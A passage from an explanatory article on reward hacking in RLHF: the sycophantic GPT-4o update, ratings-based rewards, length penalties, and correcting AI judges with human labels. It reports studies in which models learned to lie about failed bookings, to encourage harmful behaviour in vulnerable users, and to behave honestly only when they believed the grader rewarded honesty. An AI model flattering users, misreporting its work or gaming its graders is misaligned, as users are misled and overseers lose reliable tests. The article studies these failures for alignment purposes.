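
OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Employees told The New York Times in November 2025 that users of the version called HH were more likely to come back daily (reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). They also said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The employees' account seems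 to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The A/B test showed that the update improved a surrogate, the clinical-trial term for a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. It could not show that users were better off, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also supplied part of the reward.

OpenAI could have checked Prentice's equation by asking experts to judge equally rated replies from both versions, without telling them which version produced each reply. A trial-level check would have been harder because GPT-4o had received only five major updates in a year, too few to estimate how well gains in ratings predict lasting benefits.

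The incident resembles the surrogate paradox because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users responded better to the updated model even though OpenAI judged it to be worse. OpenAI published no measurement of the true outcome before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how large the loss was.

### Adding a second reward

Let r₁ be the existing reward, r₂ the reward based on ratings, and w the weight on r₂. Training then maximises r₁ + w·r₂, minus the KL penalty. If π₁ is the optimal policy for r₁ alone, the exponential formula gives the new optimum as

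π ∝ π₁·exp(w·r₂/β).

Let A be 1 if a response agrees with a mistaken user and 0 if it corrects them, and write r₂ = r* + e₂. When w·r₂/β varies little, the covariance formula gives the change in the average of A as about

w·Cov_π₁(A, r*)/β + w·Cov_π₁(A, e₂)/β.

The first term is negative if correcting the user is better than agreeing. The second term, which is due to error, is positive if the ratings overrate agreement. With these signs, agreement increases when the second term is larger in magnitude than the first.

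Suppose the reference policy agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. The existing reward scores corrections 1 point higher than agreement, and the ratings reward scores agreement 2 points higher than corrections. At β = 0.5, the optimal policies are:

| Weight on ratings (w) | Total reward for agreeing minus correcting | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 8% |
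| 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | +1 | 65% |

At w = 0.25, the total reward still ranks every correction above every agreeing response, so a test of its ranking accuracy would show no errors. But the policy agrees with mistaken users more than twice as often as it would without the ratings. An update can therefore be more sycophantic than the previous version because its reward discourages sycophancy less strongly, even though it still discourages it.

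A second reward can also dilute the first even if it doesn't favour agreement. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, standardise the total reward. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and equally spread out, standardising divides their sum by √(1 + w²), which shrinks the existing reward's 1-point gap to 0.71 when w = 1. In the example, 6% of responses would then agree with the mistaken user, up from 3%. OpenAI's description of a weakened primary signal fits either explanation. Neither account gives the weights or the training algorithm.

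Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. In this notation, with r̂ for the total reward,

λ = β·log(E_π0[exp(r̂/β) | A = 1] / E_π0[exp(r̂/β) | A = 0]),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping it from agreeing more often than the reference policy. At w = 1 in the example, λ is 1 and agreement falls from 65% back to 20%. At w = 0.25 the penalty is zero, because 8% is already below the reference policy's 20%. A developer who wants to match the previous release would need a stricter limit. The method also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

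### Do people prefer agreement?

The mechanism requires ratings that favour agreement in cases where agreeing is wrong. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then used the features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but any single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

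Optimising against a reward model trained partly on such data had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, this sycophancy increased. The two experiments started from different policies, and the covariance between agreement and reward depends on which responses a policy writes. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy in one policy and reduce it in another.

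More recent work separates appropriate agreement from sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how valid users' claims were and how far each response agreed with them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
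|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The most important exception for ChatGPT is the large gap on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest in this situation, because raters tend to reward answers that agree with their own mistakes. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts. The Arena result fits the conjecture but does not confirm it, since the datasets also differ in prompts and instructions.

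Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the query raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Sycophancy was therefore still measurable in October 2026, but because the study compares conditions rather than years, it doesn't show whether sycophancy has fallen since the incident.

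### Experiments with user feedback

Meta ran the closest published equivalent of OpenAI's update with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

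| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in reactions, as the covariance formula predicts for small changes. The ratio is uncertain, however, because the confidence interval for the gain at the lower weight runs from about 1% to 19%. The tone also became more cheerful. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished.

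Before this training, Han and colleagues checked the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found that its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the Love reaction rate. This is strong trial-level evidence that the score predicts reactions, but not that reactions predict whether replies are good. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to remain active in the second week, but this association between users does not show that training for Love reactions keeps people active.

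The Meta experiment did not measure sycophancy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious failures in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and failed, but the user could not see the error. The assistant learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip.

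In another task, some simulated users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. An A/B test that reports averages would be just as likely to miss the harm, because the affected group is small and its members give good ratings.

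Two remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy task even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data, although scores on the standard tests improved. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to subtler attempts to discourage users from making them. The simulated feedback was deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show that training on ratings can produce such behaviour but don't measure how often real ratings do.

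### What OpenAI promised, and a limit of testing

After the incident, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release. In an earlier account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Blocking a launch on the testers' judgement addresses the April failure most directly, because their doubts were the only warning OpenAI had. Long-term satisfaction would be another surrogate, and Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

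Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what different parties wanted. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and a second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their grader is said to prefer, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

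On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the trend was not a general increase in obedience.

The researchers then created a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its work.

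| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader valued completion and leadership valued honesty | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty and leadership valued completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed graders rewarded honesty would have found it more honest than the early one. In this setting, its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify records.

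Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The failure also differed from GPT-4o's, since the late checkpoint favoured the grader over the users, while GPT-4o flattered users. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o reasoned about its grader. But a model that does so could pass a sycophancy test because it recognises what the test rewards, and still flatter users when it believes that their ratings determine its reward.

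## A length penalty that made answers overconfident

When a reward encourages an unwanted habit, developers can try to correct the reward. They have the most practice doing this with length, because reward models often score long answers higher than their content deserves. Lamparth and colleagues found that a simple length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made the model more confident and less accurate. They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the optimisation onto another feature.

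### How reward models come to prefer long answers

A longer answer is often more informative, so people choose it slightly more often. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 56% of pairs in WebGPT (general questions), 60% in Stack (technical questions) and 63% in RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences).

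The reward models exaggerated this tendency. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 across the three models. Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to a small number of easy examples. On most comparisons, the reward models gave the two answers similar scores. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the models were confidently wrong.

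Training with PPO made the answers longer. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
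| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

By this measure, the learned rewards were hardly better than counting words. AI judges picked the winners, and they may also favour length. But length alone does not explain the wins on WebGPT and RLCD, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of comparisons on those datasets. Training for length under a KL penalty probably changed the content as well.

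Reward models are still biased by length, but they no longer always favour long answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on data in which the preferred responses were shorter on average, yet its scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark. But *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer solutions much lower scores in mathematics. Lamparth and colleagues describe recent reward models that prefer short answers because their developers had selected the training data to counter length bias.

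### Penalising length

Singhal and colleagues had little success with a length penalty, and training failed on two of the three datasets. On RLCD the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Balancing the data, so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, worked very well on Stack but left the WebGPT reward model's accuracy close to chance.

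Lamparth and colleagues measured what a length penalty changes besides answer length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
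| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" use tokens, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

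The experiment doesn't establish that the change in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may simply have given the model less room to work out the facts. The penalty was also the same size however strongly the reward model favoured length. Skywork's developers had selected data to counter length bias, so the penalty may have added a preference for short answers instead of removing one for long answers.

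### Why a correction moves other features

To measure how strongly a reward depends on each feature, Lamparth and colleagues fit a linear regression on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses for checking the reward. If Φ is the list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the coefficients are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹·E[Φ·r̂].

To correct feature i, they subtract its part of the reward:

r̂′ = r̂ − g_i·φ_i.

On the audit set, this makes the coefficient on feature i exactly zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged.

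The policy, however, responds to covariances. By the covariance formula for small changes in reward, removing g₁·φ₁ shifts the average of another feature φ_j by about

−g₁·Cov(φ₁, φ_j)/β,

where the covariance is taken over the policy's responses. A correction for length therefore changes every feature that is correlated with length.

Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers hedge more. The learned reward is length plus confidence, and β = 1. The formula is exact in this case.

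| Reward | Coefficient on length | Coefficient on confidence | Average length after training | Average confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length removed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, even though the coefficient on confidence stays the same. Confident answers tend to be short, so rewarding length had also limited confidence. If confident answers tended to be long, removing the length reward would have lowered confidence instead.

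Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. Regressing the original reward on confidence alone gives a slope of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because confident answers also lose points for being short. Once length is removed from the reward, the slope is 1. In both cases, the slope equals the policy's average shift in confidence. The audit misses the change because its regression includes both features, and the coefficient on confidence in that regression is 1 both before and after length is removed.

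Measurement error causes a related problem. Suppose the reward model actually rewards thoroughness, and token count measures thoroughness with a reliability of 0.5. In the example, the regression would give coefficients of 0.43 on token count and 0.71 on confidence, even though the true effects of thoroughness and confidence are both 1. Subtracting 0.43 times the token count would leave more than half of the reward for thoroughness, yet a new regression on the same audit set would show no dependence on length.

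If the reward is not linear, the correction also depends on which responses are in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that included the square of length. When the audit set contained average responses, the estimated coefficient on length was 1.0. When it contained much shorter responses, the coefficient was −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length. The two corrections had opposite effects on true reward.

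A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

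### Outcomes that a fixed audit cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by how true reward changes and whether any spurious feature other than the corrected one shifts. They call a feature spurious if, on the audit set, it adds no information about true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. If true reward rises, the correction is a successful mitigation when no other spurious feature shifts and a contaminated success when one does. If true reward falls, the correction is an overcorrection when no other spurious feature shifts and a harmful substitution when one does. True reward can also stay unchanged, with or without a shift in another spurious feature.

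They prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even one that uses the true reward of every response in the set. The proof changes only the reference policy, so the audit set, the rewards and β stay the same. The table adapts their construction. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Every feature has variance 1, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and β = 1.

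| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in average confidence | Change in average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations describe the reference policy's responses, which the audit set does not contain, so every audit score, including ranking accuracy and the correlation between learned and true reward, is the same in all four rows. The result applies to benchmarks such as RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

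The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be informative in typical cases. The theorem also assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy, a developer who knows β can weight each one by exp(r̂/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that are rare in the sample.

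A developer can always identify the outcome by training one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then measuring the averages of true reward and every spurious feature on both policies' outputs. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these averages, but the result gives developers a concrete list of things to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N selection or a short training run, testing at least two reference policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

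The method needs true reward on new outputs, which usually means human labels. It can rule out shifts only in the features the developer chose to measure. Even in those features, the average can stay the same while the spread changes, for example if some answers become overconfident and others too hesitant.

### How published corrections perform

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better results from trained policies but did not track enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on a trained policy. None of the 30 measured confidence on a policy's outputs. Many of the methods may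 still work well despite the missing evidence.

The researchers also tested two published methods on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the correction. The AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

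The overall correlation was misleading because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher scores, which creates a correlation even if the reward model ignores length when it compares answers to the same prompt. Correcting for that correlation penalises length where there was no bias. The policy only chooses among answers to one prompt at a time, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting each prompt's average from the reward and the features before fitting the regression.

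The other method removes a direction corresponding to the bias from the reward model's internal state. It did better and still improved results for four of the five reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which introduced the method, also applied it to sycophancy. The researchers measured how often a reward model that had preferred the correct answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the method lowered this rate from 50% to 36% on MMLU but raised it from 76% to 89% on a multiple-choice mathematics test.

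A method that relies on a linear measure of length bias can also miss bias that it has changed but not removed. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that an earlier method, ODIN, reduced the preference for very long answers mainly by shifting it to medium-length ones. The paper's own method models the relation between length and reward as a curve, and generally achieved higher length-adjusted win rates.

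### The best case for debiasing

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, is one of the strongest examples of removing a bias without reducing quality. While the reward model learns from preferences, a small classifier learns to predict from the reward model's internal state which of two responses is longer. Training rewards accurate preferences but penalises internal states that make this prediction easy. Unlike a linear correction, this can remove curved relationships, and it lets the reward model keep whatever else it has learned about quality.

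DIR lowered the correlation between length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47, but the policies trained with it clearly improved. Li and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks.

| | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Open Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 49.0 | 72.3 |
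| Plain length penalty | 61.4 | 47.2 | 65.1 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 55.9 | 72.6 |

On a separate chat test, the policy trained with DIR won 54% of comparisons against the baseline and averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with the baseline's 754. A second starting model improved by a similar amount, from an average of 55.7 to 59.3. Part of the gain on TriviaQA may come from learning the expected answer format, since the second model, which had received less training, already scored 48.5 before PPO.

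Under the plain penalty, MMLU fell by seven points here while TriviaQA rose, the reverse of the pattern in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The harm from a length penalty therefore seems to depend on the model and the training setup. Results from a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with one reward model cannot show which skills will suffer in other setups.

Correcting several biases together might prevent one from replacing another. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to many responses in a preference dataset, mostly preferred ones, and then corrected for length and sycophancy together. In the harder of two settings, this reduced both biases, though each slightly less than correcting it alone did. The reward model's accuracy when rejected responses began with the phrase rose from 79.7% to 85.1%, compared with 86.2% from correcting sycophancy alone. The correlation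 between reward and length fell from 0.47 to 0.42, compared with 0.41 from correcting length alone.

These tests of joint correction measured the reward model on fixed data, so they don't show how a trained policy would behave. Li and colleagues also did not report how correcting length alone affected sycophancy, which would have directly tested for substitution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases at once by adjusting selected neurons, but it uses 500 examples from RewardBench to set how many to adjust, so that choice is open to the same problem as any other fixed audit.

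## Correcting an AI judge with a small sample of human labels

The corrections for length and sycophancy each target a known bias, but a developer can estimate the average quality of a policy's replies without knowing the judge's biases. The judge scores every reply, people label a small random sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average score over all replies. This works well for evaluating a fixed policy but is harder to apply to training, because training changes the replies on which the judge makes its errors.

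### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the judge scores N replies and people label n of them. The estimate of the average true reward is

(average of r̂ over all N replies) − (average of e over the n labelled replies).

If people label a random sample, the second average is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error, so the whole estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. When n is much smaller than N, its variance is roughly

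Var(e)/n + Var(r̂)/N.

The precision of the corrected estimate therefore depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on their average size. If a judge overrates every reply by 20 points, the correction removes the whole error, and the estimate is as precise as it would be with a perfect judge.

For example, suppose people would rate a policy's replies 68 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The judge's scores have the same spread but average 74, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. The judge scores 10,000 replies and people label 200.

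| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | 74 | 0.2 |
| Human labels alone | 68 | 1.4 |
| Judge's scores minus average error | 68 | 0.7 |

Without the judge, it would take about 740 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The judge alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73.6 to 74.4, which excludes the true value.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces this formula to a 1976 survey-sampling paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Survey statisticians often had some information about a whole population, for example from a census, but had answers from only a small sample because they were expensive to collect. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) used machine-learning predictions as the population-wide information and extended the approach to quantities such as quantiles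 and regression coefficients. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also notes the link to survey sampling, where most work concerned averages and totals.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. In the earlier example of a pass-or-fail judge, the updated policy's replies had a 56% approval rate. The judge's errors on those replies have a variance of 0.262, while the human verdicts have a variance of only 0.246. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a tuning parameter that controls how far the estimate relies on the predictions. The judge's scores are multiplied by a weight c wherever they appear, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed c. The most precise choice is

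c = Cov(r*, r̂)/Var(r̂).

With this weight and a large N, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²)·Var(r*)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. For the pass-or-fail judge, c is 0.45 and ρ² is 0.13, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only 13%.

ρ² must be at least 0.5 to halve the number of labels needed. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no such correction can save more than half of the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Developers of the most capable models are often in this position. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

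Comparing two policies requires a separate correction for each. In the same example, the judge's errors averaged −15 points before the update and +24 after it. A developer who pools equal numbers of labels from both versions finds an average error of +4.5 points and subtracts it from both pass rates. The corrected rates are 45.5% and 75.5%, so the update still appears to gain 30 points, although approval fell by 9. Mozer shows that the bias in the estimated change equals the difference between the two average errors, so collecting more labels does not reduce it.

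Using human labels also avoids guessing which of the judge's preferences are mistakes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, with a correlation of 0.79. With the correction, the method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

### Testing whether a calibration carries over

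Collecting enough labels for a full correction of every policy is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, try to reuse the labels from one policy for others. Their procedure is the surrogate index described earlier, with a test added as a third step:

1. The developer uses human labels on a base policy's replies to fit f, the expected true reward given the judge's score. The fitted curve never falls as the score rises, and f can also use the length of the reply.
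2. The average of f over a new policy's replies is the estimate of that policy's true reward.
3. People label a small sample of the new policy's replies, typically 50 to 200, and the developer tests whether the average residual r* − f is zero.

If the test fails, the developer refits f with labels from the new policy or declines to report an average. The test targets the right quantity because, for any policy π,

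E_π[r*] − E_π[f] = E_π[r* − f].

The estimate is therefore unbiased exactly when the average residual is zero. This condition is weaker than Prentice's, which requires replies with the same score to be equally good on average whichever policy wrote them. The average residual can be zero even when there are errors at individual scores, because those errors can cancel.

Suppose f predicts 90% approval for replies that pass the judge and 40% for those that fail. A new policy passes half the time, and people approve of 80% of its passing replies and 50% of its failing ones. The average residual is zero and the estimate of 65% is correct, but f is off by 10 points for both groups. A developer who shows users only the passing replies would expect 90% approval and get 80%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately in ten score bands when such errors matter.

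A small sample reliably detects only large shifts. For the earlier update, f would predict 80% approval when the actual rate is 56%, an average residual of −0.24. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 0.05, so the test would easily detect this shift. But a shift must be at least 13 points for the same sample to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### A study of five policies

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on five policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to write unhelpful, confusing replies. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 stood in for humans, so the study measures how well the method recovers GPT-5's scores, not people's opinions. The judge and GPT-5 both come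 from OpenAI, and the study cannot reveal mistakes they share.

The calibrated scores put 99% of policy pairs in the right order when they used the full set of prompts and labels for 5% of the base policy's replies, about 250. This method cost $4.05, excluding the residual tests, while scoring everything with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Averaged over all sample sizes and label shares, the calibrated scores ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores. The task was fairly easy because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy.

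Calibration made a larger difference to the estimated averages, reducing their typical error by 72%. The 95% confidence intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Calibrated intervals that treated f as exact contained it between 15% and 52% of the time, because a curve fitted to a few hundred labels is uncertain. This rose to about 95% when the researchers refitted f on resampled data and added the average residual from labelled replies not used to fit it. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration was known to be wrong.

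That policy failed the residual test. Its average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the calibrated judge greatly overrated its replies. The other three policies passed. The researchers ran these tests with labels for a quarter of the replies, about 1,240 per policy, many more than they recommend in practice. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs and overrated them by 0.065 on average, which the test also detected.

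A calibrated score can become biased when a policy improves, because the share of good replies no longer matches the labelled sample. Developers should expect this shift, since training is supposed to increase that share. In one comparison of response pairs, the first response won 51% of the time. The calibrated estimate was about 0.14 too low when the labelled sample contained 30% wins, and about 0.14 too high when it contained 70%. Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity left a bias below 0.007, because those rates do not depend on how common wins are. However, calibration was much more precise when the two samples had the same share of wins.

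### Why reweighting old replies failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new policies using only replies that the base policy had already written. The standard method gives each old reply the weight

W = π(y | x)/π0(y | x),

where π is the new policy and π0 the base. Replies that the new policy would write more often then count for more, and E_π0[W·r*] equals E_π[r*] exactly if the base policy can produce every reply that the new one can.

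| Method | Policy pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| New replies, raw judge scores | 91% |
| New replies, calibrated scores and length | 94% |
| Old replies, ordinary weights | 38% |
| Old replies, stabilised weights | 47% |
| Old and new replies combined | 94% |

Guessing would get 50%. The weights fail partly because each one is a product of per-token factors. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted replies that would give the same precision. As a share of the data, it is 1/E_π0[W²]. If each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01, this share is 14% for 200-token replies and 0.7% for 500-token replies. In the study, it was below 1% for the three policies that differed from the base.

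Stabilising the weights, which makes them more equal, raised the effective sample size above 80% but hardly improved the ranking. More equal weights stop a few replies from dominating but cannot supply replies that the base policy never produced. Only 19 to 49% of the old replies resembled what these three policies typically produce. The token probabilities were also unreliable. For the copy of the base model with a different seed, all the weights should have been 1, yet the effective sample size was 26% before stabilisation. The researchers could not separate the effects of these two problems.

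Generating new replies is cheap for a language model, so evaluation rarely needs these weights.

### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developer has N pairs of responses labelled by an AI judge and a smaller set of n pairs labelled by people. For a pair (y₁, y₂), let z be 1 if people prefer the first response and 0 otherwise, and let ẑ be the judge's verdict. DPO's implicit reward gap is

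h = β·[log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂))],

and its loss ℓ is −log σ(h) when the label is 1 and −log σ(−h) when it is 0. The developer wants the average loss with human labels on the judge's pairs, which one can write as

E[ℓ(z)] = E[ℓ(ẑ)] − E[ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)].

The first term needs only the judge's labels. The second is the judge's average error, measured in units of loss, and the developer estimates it from the human-labelled pairs, which the judge also labels. Those pairs often come from an older dataset, so each one gets a density-ratio weight

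w = p_J(y₁)·p_J(y₂)/(p_H(y₁)·p_H(y₂)),

where p_J and p_H are the probabilities of a response under the models that wrote the judge's pairs and the human-labelled pairs. Suppose the judge makes most of its mistakes when the responses differ greatly in length, and such pairs make up 80% of the judge's data but 50% of the human-labelled data. They should then count 1.6 times and the rest 0.4 times. The debiased loss is

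(1/N)·Σ ℓ(ẑ) − (1/n)·Σ w·[ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)].

Since log σ(h) − log σ(−h) = h, the correction simplifies, and the loss becomes

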